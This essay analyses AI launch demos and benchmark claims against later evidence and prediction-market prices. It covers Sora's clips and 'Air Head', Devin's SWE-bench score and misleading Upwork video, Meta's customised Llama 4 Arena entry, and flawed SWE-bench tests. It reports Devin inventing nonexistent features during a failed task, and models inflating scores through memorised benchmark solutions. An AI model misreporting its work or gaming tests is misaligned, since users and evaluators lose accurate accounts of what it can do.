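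Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also took requests on Twitter. Business Insider quoted his invitation to "reply with captions for videos you'd like to see". *OpenAI's latest model takes video generation to the next level* (O'Leary, 2024) lists dogs recording a podcast, a drone race on Mars and sea creatures riding bicycles among the results. Because the requests came from strangers, OpenAI was less likely to have rehearsed the tasks or trained Sora specially for them. But OpenAI chose which requests to answer and could make several attempts at each. If Sora could handle only one request in ten, 1,000 replies would still include about 100 that it could handle.

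### "Air Head"

OpenAI also gave a few artists early access. Shy Kids, a production company in Toronto, used Sora to make "Air Head", a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. OpenAI presented the film on 25 March 2024 in *Sora* (2024), a page of artists' first impressions.

Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, explained the process in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). All the footage came from Sora, but Sora had no feature for making one shot match the next. The balloon sometimes came out in the wrong colour, with a face on it or with a string hanging down the character's shirt. The team removed the faces and strings, recoloured the balloon, sped up clips that had come out in slow motion and enlarged the low-resolution picture. Sora did not produce a camera move up from the character's jeans to his balloon, so the team generated a tall picture and created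 the movement by cropping it. Cederberg recorded the voice himself.

He guessed that the team had generated about 300 seconds of footage for every second in the film. He warned that his maths was bad, and his other estimate, "hundreds of generations" of 10 to 20 seconds each, suggests a lower ratio. The film used about 90 seconds of footage, so a ratio of 300:1 would mean 27,000 seconds, or between 1,350 and 2,700 clips. Five hundred clips averaging 15 seconds would give a ratio of about 83:1. Each clip took 10 to 20 minutes to generate, so the higher ratio would have needed at least 225 hours of processing in a project that lasted two weeks at most. That is possible, especially if Sora could generate several clips at once, but it makes the lower ratio more plausible.

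Neither ratio is a failure rate. Shy Kids worked like documentary makers, who collect much more footage than they need and find the story while editing, so they probably discarded some good clips too. Cederberg gave one rough success rate in the interview, where he said he thought a request for a camera pan would work about six times in ten.

Futurism wrote that the film involved more human work than OpenAI initially suggested, and heise online's *Sora's "Air Head"* reported that OpenAI had not mentioned any post-production. OpenAI's page does state that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated, but the known copies of the page date from after the interview, so OpenAI may have added that sentence later.

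### Tests after the public release

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after showing the clips. The public received Sora Turbo, a new version that was much faster than the February version, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). Users were therefore not testing quite the same system that had produced the clips.

Brownlee, who had been very impressed in February, found that the front and back legs of moving subjects swapped places. Digital Trends' *Is this really the best Sora can do* reported his review alongside another user's clip of a gymnast whose arms, legs and head change places as she tumbles. Willison (2024) described in *Sora* how he asked for a pelican riding a bicycle. Halfway through the clip, the pelican was suddenly cycling in the opposite direction. He didn't think this mattered much, because OpenAI had designed the product for people who would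 edit and remix the clips.

Gary Marcus argued in February that more data would not fix Sora's problems with physics. In *Sora still appears to have trouble*, he noted that the wolf pups in one of the original clips popped in and out of existence, and that Brownlee's review described similar problems in the new release. These trials don't give a failure rate, because they were informal and people are more likely to share an absurd failure than an ordinary success.

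*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (January 2025) tested Sora and five other systems more systematically. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a model the beginning of a video, and the model must predict what happens next in scenes that depend on the behaviour of, for example, fluids, light or magnets. The researchers concluded that physical understanding was "severely limited" in all six systems and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. This suggests that the realism of the clips viewers saw in February 2024 was a poor guide to how well Sora understood physics.

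*VBench-2.0* (2025) compared Sora with three rival systems two months later. It used low-resolution, five-second Sora clips, so its scores have little bearing on whether Sora could sustain a scene for a minute, the most striking feature of the launch.

### The market on AI films

Scott Alexander opened the Manifold market *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full...* about a year before the launch. Traders bet on whether an AI will by then be able to make a whole high-quality film from a single prompt. His example is a prompt for a 120-minute crossover between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". It does not have to fool everyone into thinking people made it, and the AI does not have to be available to the public as long as its existence is confirmed.

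Alexander will decide the outcome himself, and traders disagree about how strict he will be. Some think a coherent film with minor visual glitches would be enough, while others expect him to require one that feels like a real film. The price depends heavily on this standard. In a companion market, Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality...*, the film only has to be as good as a famously bad one such as *The Room*. That market stood at 68% in September 2024, when the main market was at about 40%.

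In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander reported that the main market had jumped from about 30% to about 40% when the clips came out. The later prices come from copies of the market's page and from the list *Markets by Scott Alexander*, which gives the latest known price.

| Date of price | Price | Traders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Sora | about 30% | not given | Astral Codex Ten |
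| By 19 February 2024 | about 40% | not given | Astral Codex Ten |
| About autumn 2024 | 40% | 3,100 | Manifold |
| Winter 2024–25 | 37–40% | not given | Manifold |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | 3,700 | Manifold |
| April 2026 | 26% | 4,400 | Manifold |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | 4,463 | Alexander |

An archive saved the autumn 2024 copy in 2025, but its newest comments are from August and September 2024. The winter prices come from trades made after the public release. They show no clear drop after users found the swapping legs, although the daily trading history might show a brief one.

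The price may have held because OpenAI had already disclosed Sora's flaws in February. Traders who had read the launch page knew about the missing bite marks and vanishing wolf pups, so they learned little from similar failures in December. The Physics-IQ result was more informative because it covered six systems and a fixed set of tasks, but it is unclear whether traders noticed, since no prices are known from immediately before and after it.

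### The belief-movement test

For a rational forecaster, the squared changes in a forecast equal the fall in its uncertainty, p(1−p), on average. Here is the calculation for the prices of 30%, 40%, 38%, 26% and 32%:

| Change | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 0.0100 | −0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| 40% to 38% | 0.0004 | 0.0044 | −0.0040 |
| 38% to 26% | 0.0144 | 0.0432 | −0.0288 |
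| 26% to 32% | 0.0036 | −0.0252 | 0.0288 |
| Total | 0.0284 | −0.0076 | 0.0360 |

The price moved, but traders ended up slightly less certain than they began, which leaves an excess of 0.036. Overreaction would produce an excess above zero, but this one is far too small to prove anything. The market's total movement was less than 1% of the 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for the test.

The last two changes cancel out, so almost all the excess comes from the rise in February 2024. Any ten-point rise from 30% produces an excess of 0.04, and any ten-point fall from 30% produces −0.04. The result is therefore positive mainly because traders took the news as good, and the test does not show whether they were right.

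Alexander reported the prices before and after Sora because he was writing about its effect. Looking at a market because it has just jumped makes large movements appear more common than they are, although missing the days in between does not by itself bias the test. A fair test would use prices from a fixed schedule, such as the first day of every month, for every market on AI video.

### The closure of Sora

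On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version developers could build into their own products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cited a report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work.

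Traders disagreed about what the closure meant for the film market. An automated trader called it "a major negative signal", reasoning that the company best placed to solve the problem had abandoned it. Another trader replied that OpenAI had not announced an end to its research on video models. Axios had reported that the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics. The market also doesn't require a public product. The closure made OpenAI less likely to produce the film, but it was weak evidence about what AI video could do.

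One trader admitted selling on the news and perhaps being "a little hasty" in pushing the price so low. The price was 26% in April and 32% in June, which fits an overreaction that traders later corrected. However, the price just before the announcement is unknown, and other news could have caused the recovery.

Most of the fall from 38% in May 2025 could have happened without the closure. Suppose traders thought a suitable AI was equally likely to arrive in any month before January 2028, provided it had not arrived already. If none arrived, the price would fall to about 27% by mid-April 2026 because less time would remain. If traders expected it to arrive late in that period, the price should have fallen less.

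### Films made since the launch

In *Mantic Monday 2/19/24*, Alexander described what he called the dumbest possible way to make a film with AI. GPT-4 would write a plot summary and expand it into 100 points, and Sora would turn each point into a minute of video. He didn't think this would work yet, but thought it needed gradual improvements rather than a breakthrough.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had spent several weeks trying to get GPT-4 to write a decent detective plot. The model lost track of clues and causes, and it could not produce an adequate outline of the first *Harry Potter* story. The Sora clips offered no evidence about whether AI could plot a story.

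By mid-2026, someone had tried a more elaborate version of the plan. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a LessWrong post, describes a film that language models made with short clips from a video generator. The footage in the film would cost $645.40 at the post's price of $0.10 per second, which implies a length of about 108 minutes. The author had discarded another 45,007 seconds, so the project generated about eight seconds for every second it used, far below Cederberg's guess of 300. The two projects had different standards, and the author still called video generators "pretty bad", so the difference doesn't show that the newer generator is 37 times as reliable.

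A high discard rate would not rule out a YES in Alexander's market. One trader pointed out that if one clip in 50 were good enough, a second AI could pick out the good ones. At $0.10 per second, the footage for a 120-minute film made at 300:1 would cost about $216,000, very little for a big-budget film. Cherry-picking could be part of a legitimate production method here. Getting a machine to choose clips that fit together, as people did for "Air Head", is harder.

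In July 2026, FutureSearch (2026), a company that produces forecasts with AI, judged a YES "very unlikely" on almost the same question. It noted that leading systems still generated clips lasting seconds. Two AI films of 75 and 95 minutes existed, but people had chosen and edited the footage from thousands of separately generated clips. The forecast was more pessimistic than the latest known market price of 32%, although FutureSearch's question required a film of at least 90 minutes and set the deadline at 1 January 2028.

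### Narrower questions about Sora

A question about a few seconds of video can resolve much sooner than one about a whole film. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* required a five-second clip of one animal doing something harder than standing or walking, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping. The clip had to be realistic enough that fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect it in a compilation of 20 clips. More than one such clip had to exist, but the rules explicitly allowed cherry-picking and did not require a high success rate.

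The creator, a user called Jacy, resolved an earlier version NO at the end of 2024 and this one NO on 30 January 2026. Jacy rejected a Dalmatian whose legs passed through solid objects and a Google wildlife film that was mostly walking. A Sora clip of a snake in a desert came closest, but Jacy thought it was probably too short and its movement was rather simple.

A 120-minute film contains 1,440 five-second stretches, yet nearly two years after the puppies in the snow, nobody had satisfied Jacy with a handful. The comparison is not exact, because a film can avoid difficult animal movements and Alexander does not require perfect realism. The result also depended on one person's judgement. A trader posted about two dozen links to Sora clips, and Jacy admitted to not going through them all, so a suitable clip may have existed even though the question resolved NO.

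Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) concerns a release date, which should be easier to judge because it is a matter of record. But the question opened two months after OpenAI first showed Sora, too late to capture the first reaction, and attracted only 21 forecasters. A copy of the page from October 2025 still showed an estimate later than 30 December 2025, although OpenAI had released Sora in December 2024. Forecasters had plainly stopped using the question by then, so the estimate doesn't show what people expected when they first saw the clips.

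### Was the ten-point rise too large?

One reason to think traders overreacted is that a film needs more than good footage. The probability of a YES is the chance that AI will produce good enough footage, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it will also manage the script, the sound and the joining of scenes. If the clips changed only the first chance, that chance had to rise by a third to take the price from 30% to 40%. A trader who started at 60% would have had to move to 80%, and one who started at 75% would have had to become certain. It would be absurd to become certain on the evidence of selected clips with visible mistakes.

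One of the largest holders of NO shares commented on Astral Codex Ten that Sora was roughly in line with expectations. The trader thought the pictures were very good but the inconsistencies would become far worse in a film with several characters. Someone who had already expected a system like Sora by early 2024 had little reason to change their forecast.

But the change in odds was modest. Moving from 30% to 40% means judging that OpenAI was about 1.6 times as likely to have such clips by now if the film will be possible by 2028 as if it won't. Sora's clips were longer and more coherent than its rivals', and a complete clip can show that a capability exists even if it is cherry-picked. OpenAI's technical report also included comparisons in which the same prompts produced much better video with more training compute. OpenAI chose those examples too, but they were relevant to a market with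 almost four years left to run.

The price also held for more than a year. If traders had assumed a constant monthly chance of success, it would have fallen from 40% to about 29% by May 2025, but it was still at 38%. Progress by other companies may have made up for the shrinking time left, just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have helped the April 2022 forecasts. A trader on the Manifold page noted that the price had barely changed when Google released Veo 3, a video model with built-in sound, and took this as a sign that the market was well calibrated, but another replied that the evidence didn't establish this. If traders had already counted on steady progress when they raised the price in February 2024, they had less reason to raise it again for Veo 3.

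The starting price of 30% may have been too low. Alexander could not explain why the market had fallen so far between late 2023 and early 2024, but a commenter recalled that a trader called Mira had sold all her shares at the start of the year. Large trades moved this market, and in autumn 2024 a single purchase of 1,000 mana took the price from 38% to 34%. If Mira's sale left the price five points too low, traders drawn in by the launch may have corrected that error while also reacting to the clips. Only the rise from 35% to 40% would then be due to Sora, which would mean traders considered the clips just 1.24 times as likely if the film will be possible as if it won't.

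## Devin, March 2024

Devin is an AI system that writes software. A user describes a job in a chat, and Devin plans the work, edits and runs code, and looks things up in a web browser, all on its own computer. The start-up Cognition introduced it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". The launch page included videos of selected jobs and reported that Devin had solved 13.86% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Google had also published scores alongside the Gemini video, but Cognition's score was low enough to work as a warning, because Devin had failed about six problems in seven.

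*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) showed seven sample jobs. Devin built a website, set up training for another AI model and fixed bugs in the code for a programming book. In one video it fixed a logarithm calculation in a mathematics package. This was a success selected from the SWE-bench problems, and Devin's overall success rate on them appeared further down the same page.

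If Devin's success rate on every kind of job had matched its SWE-bench score, Cognition would have needed about 50 attempts, on average, to collect seven successes. Any company could make that many, so the videos gave little reason to think that Devin usually did better than its score.

### How Cognition arrived at 13.86%

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an *issue*, a report of a bug or a request for a feature, which a programmer later resolved by changing the code. At least one test failed before the programmer's change and passed after it. An AI system receives the issue and the project's code from before the change, and must write its own. It succeeds only if all the tests then pass.

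Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, reports that staff ran Devin on 570 randomly chosen problems, about a quarter of the set, and that it solved 79. That result implies a success rate of roughly 11% to 17% on the whole set, so the random choice of problems can't explain Devin's lead over earlier systems.

The size of that lead depends on which earlier result Devin is compared with. In earlier "assisted" tests, researchers told the language model exactly which files to change, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 4.80% of the problems. In "unassisted" tests, a search program picked out files whose text resembled the issue, and Claude 2 solved 1.96%. Devin received no list of files, so Cognition compared it with the unassisted result. Devin's score was seven times that result and about three times the assisted one.

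Cognition acknowledged that neither comparison was strictly fair. Devin could move freely through the whole project, run its code, read the error messages and try again for up to 45 minutes. Of the problems it solved, 72% took more than ten minutes. Some of the improvement therefore came from letting a model check its own work rather than from a more capable model. Other developers could copy this method, which made the score less impressive as a measure of Cognition's lead but more useful for forecasting the field.

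Contamination was another worry, because the projects are so popular that the models underlying Devin had almost certainly seen their code in training, though so had the earlier models. Devin could also have looked up the original solutions. To guard against this, Cognition removed later versions of the code from Devin's computer and read through its successful runs to check that it had not found the answers online. Cognition also published Devin's changes and the program that graded them, so outsiders could confirm that the changes passed the tests. They still had to rely on Cognition's account of how Devin had produced them.

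In a separate experiment on 100 problems, Cognition let Devin see the tests in advance, and the success rate rose to 23%. One of the new successes revealed a flaw in the benchmark, because the test for a problem in Django, a package for building websites, required an error message whose exact wording was not in the issue. Cognition pointed out that this made a perfect score impossible without seeing the tests. The same kind of flaw became a much larger problem two years later, when scores were high.

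### Reactions to the launch

People reacted very differently to the launch. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, thought Devin was the first demonstration of an agent that seemed to reach human-level capability. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quoted a developer who was much less impressed: "This now solves 1 out of 10 Github issues, oh wow congrats."

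The developer was judging the level of the score, but a forecaster would be at least as interested in how fast the best score was rising. A jump from 2% or 5% to 14% is a good reason to expect a better agent next year, even though it is little help in deciding whether to hire Devin this year.

The blog post *On Devin* assumed by default that all demonstrations were "supremely cherry-picked", but it still described a large change of mind. It took account of a report by a Bloomberg journalist, for whom Devin had built a website in about ten minutes, and concluded that Devin was far ahead of earlier known attempts at long tasks. Its reasoning didn't depend on the videos being typical, so it would still have held if one of them had turned out to be misleading.

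### The Upwork video

The video that caused trouble was about Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The company said Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", according to *Cognition AI Launches Devin, World's First AI Software Engineer* in Outlook Business. In the video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, then compiles a report.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the footage with the client's advertisement. The client had posted a link to some existing models and asked for detailed instructions for running them on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out". The prompt left out the request for instructions, and Devin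 did not write any.

Devin also found and fixed a bug in a file it had created itself, which made it appear to be fixing the client's project. The project's existing instructions still worked after a change to one line, so most of Devin's coding was unnecessary. Brown did what the client had asked in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

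The client, a YouTuber himself, then posted his own video about what Devin had got wrong. 80 Level also reports that the AI researcher Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in the search box when Cognition's staff chose the job. The staff had apparently searched for a particular kind of task.

Brown found the problems in Cognition's Devin demonstration from a public advertisement and the file names and timestamps visible on Devin's screen, whereas Parmy Olson had needed an answer from Google to learn how it made the Gemini video. Viewers could have found the same problems on launch day, but it took about a month for someone to publish them. Palazzolo writes in *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?* that in the meantime, people on X and Reddit had declared that software engineering was finished as a career.

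Brown's analysis disproved the claim that the video showed a completed freelance job, but it did not show that the footage was fake. Devin had installed unfamiliar software, noticed its own errors and corrected them without help, and Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, quotes Brown himself calling it "kind of impressive". The video was still some evidence that an agent could work through a long series of steps, but almost no evidence that Devin could repair other people's code. SWE-bench had tested that ability.

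The exposure of the misleading video description gave forecasters a reason to trust Cognition less, and Cognition had run the benchmark itself. But the published code changes limited how much distrust was reasonable. Cognition could have produced 79 working repairs that Devin didn't write, but that would have been much harder than describing a video misleadingly.

### Trials by paying customers

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024, and customers began to report their own success rates. An engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). After $212 of usage, Devin had fully succeeded at the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other.

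Answer.AI published a longer trial, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, in January 2025. Out of 20 tasks, the team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Two of the successes came at the very beginning and would have worked well in a launch video. Devin copied data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet, and it built a tracker for the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn from instructions given entirely by phone.

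Later tasks that looked similar failed, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. As a result, the failures wasted a lot of time. One member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. Another time, the team asked Devin to set up several applications on a hosting service in a way that the service did not allow. Devin spent over a day trying and invented features that didn't exist.

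The trial has some weaknesses as systematic evidence. The team seems to have picked tasks as the work came up, without fixing a list beforehand. Marking the results also required judgement. The team counted research on making a chatbot as the third success, although the code was not fully correct, but counted a security review that found some real problems among imaginary ones as inconclusive.

Unfamiliar tools may have caused some of the failures. At least six of the 14 involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that Answer.AI's staff rely on but most programmers do not use. Leaving those six out raises the success rate only from 15% to 21%, so unfamiliar tools can't explain all the failures.

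The 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition had reported ten months before. Much of this is coincidence, since the tasks were different, Cognition had been changing the product, and 3 successes in 20 fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, the trial result was unsurprising given the launch score, though it would have badly disappointed anyone who had based their expectations on the seven videos. Tangermann presented the result as a revelation after almost a year of hype, although Cognition had published a similar number on its launch page.

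### Manifold's markets on SWE-bench

Two Manifold markets let traders bet directly on SWE-bench scores. *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* listed a series of thresholds and opened when the best unassisted score was 1.96%. Its companion, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, began from the assisted record of 4.80%. A score had a bearing on both markets, but the videos had almost none.

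After the launch, the creator, a user called firstuserhere, complained that Cognition's result was misleading because it covered a small subset that contained only pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Other traders replied that the whole benchmark consists of issues paired with pull requests, so any random sample would too. One added that earlier researchers had also tested GPT-4 on a random quarter of it. The creator admitted commenting "without checking in-depth".

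The objection would have mattered little for these thresholds anyway. Devin solved 13.86% of 570 randomly chosen problems, so its rate on the full set was very unlikely to be below 8%. The objection would have mattered for a threshold of 14% or 15%.

Cognition had run the test itself, which gave the traders a better reason for doubt. One of them understood the case for waiting for an independent check but suspected it would cost too much for anyone to bother, in which case "we might wait forever". The creator said the 4% and 8% thresholds would resolve YES after a few days, to make sure the result was legitimate. The wait lasted about half a year. Around September 2024, a trader who had just bought shares in the 16% threshold asked for a resolution, and someone replied that they had resolved it.

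The only evidence posted on the market's page was Cognition's own announcement. By September other developers had published agents, so whoever resolved the thresholds may have relied on their results as well. If not, the outcome rested on a company's report about its own product, which the rules of the weakly general AI question would also allow.

The companion market was about what an AI had achieved with assistance, and its description did not specify whether a better result without assistance would count. Devin's score was unassisted, because Cognition had not told it which files to edit. One trader still quoted the announcement there while buying YES on 10%. The reasoning is sensible, because a system that solves 14% of the problems without a hint should solve at least as many with one.

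No prices from March 2024 are known, so it is unclear how far traders moved. Even a jump to 99% on the 4% and 8% thresholds would have been correct. The revealing prices would be those for 50% or 80%, which the launch score had not reached, since they would show how much further progress traders inferred from it. The earliest known prices for those thresholds come from a copy stored in April 2025, shown here beside an undated copy of the companion market:

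| Threshold | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 92% |
| 60% | 97% | 89% |
| 70% | 93% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% | 79% |
| 80% | 93% | 72% |
| 85% | 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | not listed |
| 95% | 89% | not listed |

These prices can't all be right. A system that reaches 85% has also reached 80%, so the 85% threshold can't be more likely, but in the market with assistance it cost five points more. A trader could have bought YES on 80% for 0.72 mana and NO on 85% for 0.23, paying 0.95 in total and receiving at least 1 mana. Nobody had corrected the prices. The profit would have been about 5%, the money might have been tied up until the end of 2027, and only 21 people had traded in that market.

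Help finding the files also shouldn't make a high score less likely, yet the prices for assisted results were lower throughout. Traders may have expected developers to stop publishing assisted results once agents could find the files themselves. The two copies could also come from different months.

The prices, though flawed, show that this small group had not become pessimistic about coding agents. Three months after Answer.AI's trial, traders gave a 95% chance that some system would solve half of SWE-bench unassisted before 2028. They may even have been too confident about very high scores. They gave an 89% chance of a system reaching 95%, although Cognition had found that some tests require wording no system could know. The two are hard to reconcile unless traders expected the creator to accept scores on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark.

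### SWE-bench after Devin

Competitors appeared quickly. By the time of Brown's video, researchers at Princeton had released SWE-agent, whose code anyone could inspect and run, and other programmers were building free imitations of Devin, such as OpenDevin and Devika. In August 2024 the start-up Cosine claimed the lead for its own agent, Genie.

Developers then moved to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had checked for fairness. Scores on it are not directly comparable with Devin's 13.86%, because the programmers had tried to remove problems like the one in Django. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that agents would reach 85% by the middle of that year. It named Devin as an example of how coding agents would work.

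The prediction was close, but how close depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. In May 2025 OpenAI reported 83.86% for its coding model codex-1, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts passed. Anthropic reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, also with several attempts. The benchmark's public leaderboard still had no score above about 75% in July.

As in Scott Alexander's image bet, one success in eight attempts was enough to count a problem as solved. If attempts were independent, a system that solved each problem 20% of the time would score about 83% under that rule. Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so codex-1's success rate per attempt was much higher than 20%. Still, the score relied on hidden tests to identify the successful attempt, and a programmer choosing among eight candidate repairs would not have those tests.

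In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

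The 138 problems make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, so at least 16% of the full set had faulty tests. A system that scores above about 84% must have passed some of the faulty tests, perhaps by happening to write what they expected or by remembering the original solution. Gains near the top of the scale are therefore poor evidence of better programming.

The same faults would barely have affected a low score. If 16% of the problems in Devin's sample had been impossible, its success rate would have been about 17% on the others, compared with 14% on the whole sample. The benchmark could still distinguish a weak agent from a very weak one in 2024, even though it could no longer rank the best systems in 2026.

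### Overrating and underrating coding agents

Devin would have disappointed anyone who hired it in 2024 because of the Upwork video. Brown's analysis or Answer.AI's trial might have led someone to conclude that useful coding agents were many years away, but that would soon have proved wrong. The engineer who had seen Devin fail eight tasks out of ten in December 2024 was paying $500 a month to use it on his personal projects by April 2025, when he wrote a second review, *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025).

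His opinion of its reliability had hardly improved. He still found AI agents "so lacking" that he told engineers not to fear for their jobs, and he compared Devin to three to five interns, whose work an engineer has to finish. But he had changed his mind about whether an unreliable worker could be worth the money. That depends on the price and on how long it takes to recognise a failure, as well as on the success rate. Answer.AI's staff had lost hours trying to rescue bad code. Cognition itself wrote in its *Devin annual performance review 2025* that human review was still necessary.

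A high benchmark score did not guarantee that agents saved people time. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down, even as scores on SWE-bench Verified were passing 70%. Forecasters should have expected benchmark scores to rise quickly after March 2024, but they had much less evidence for predicting programmers' productivity.

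Devin's later successes deserve the same scrutiny as its first ones. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a well-known code-breaking challenge, into its two primes, using software he had developed and run with Devin. It was the largest number from the challenge that anyone had publicly factored. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes, whereas viewers of the Upwork video had no similar way to check what it showed. But the answer doesn't show how much of the work Lu did himself.

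## Llama 4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra: launches in which the test score was disputed

Cognition's benchmark score was a fairly good guide to Devin, and a better one than its videos, but scores can also mislead, because a company can often choose which version of a model to enter in a test, which results to publish and what software to run the model in. People disputed such choices after Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 and after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, traders on Polymarket had to work out which of several scores would settle their bets.

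### The Llama 4 that visitors voted on

Meta entered a version of Maverick, one of its Llama 4 language models, in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. That version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the Maverick that anyone could download.

After users asked questions, LMArena, which runs the site, released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the entry consistently gave longer answers with more formatting in these contests. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". AI News reported that LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

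In Meta's partial defence, the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had labelled its entry experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But readers could not tell from the label that the rated model was different from the one they could download. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

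Meta did not run the voting, and visitors could not see which model they were judging. The rating may have been a fair measure of the model Meta submitted, but it was a poor guide to the one it released. In September, LMArena (2025) published a stricter policy that limits the leaderboard to generally available models. That rule would not stop a company from testing many versions in private and releasing the one that did best.

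### The best of 27 private versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that LMArena had let a few companies do this without announcing it as a policy. In contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images.

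Choosing the highest-rated of many variants inflates the rating even if the variants are equally good. A rating based on a limited number of votes is off by some chance amount, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that error. If the errors in 27 ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, each rating has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of them is that much too high is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard errors above the true value.

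In a trial by Singh and colleagues, ratings had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error was about 11 points, and the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points by luck. A model with a true 21-point lead would win only 53% of decided votes, but ratings on the site are so close together that a much smaller gain can change a model's rank.

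Ratings on LMArena are so close together that identical models can rank several places apart. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. With standard errors of 11 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily explain a gap of 17. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so visitors probably preferred the higher-rated version.

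The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates variants that differ in quality, but gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary, and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could not establish that Meta had published the highest-rated one. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that the site showed their model less often than its rivals.

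Once an entry is public, new votes pull a lucky rating back towards the true value, but an advantage from tuning a model to visitors' tastes lasts. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

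How much a forecaster should discount such tuning depends on the question. Forecasters in a market that pays out on Arena ratings have no reason to discount it, since tuning can raise the rating. On the weakly general AI question, a gain from longer and chattier answers should count for almost nothing. No forecasts from just before and after the Llama 4 launch are known, so it is unclear whether forecasters on either question adjusted correctly.

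Private variants also make the leaderboard harder to predict. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model took it on November 20, and another Google model took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly top the board twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once. Traders who bet on the leader at the end of a month therefore have to guess what unreleased versions each company has.

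### GPT-5 and the August market

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*. Some charts in the broadcast were drawn wrongly, including one in which the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz compared the scale of the presentation to the Death Star and judged the product "a good, but not great, model".

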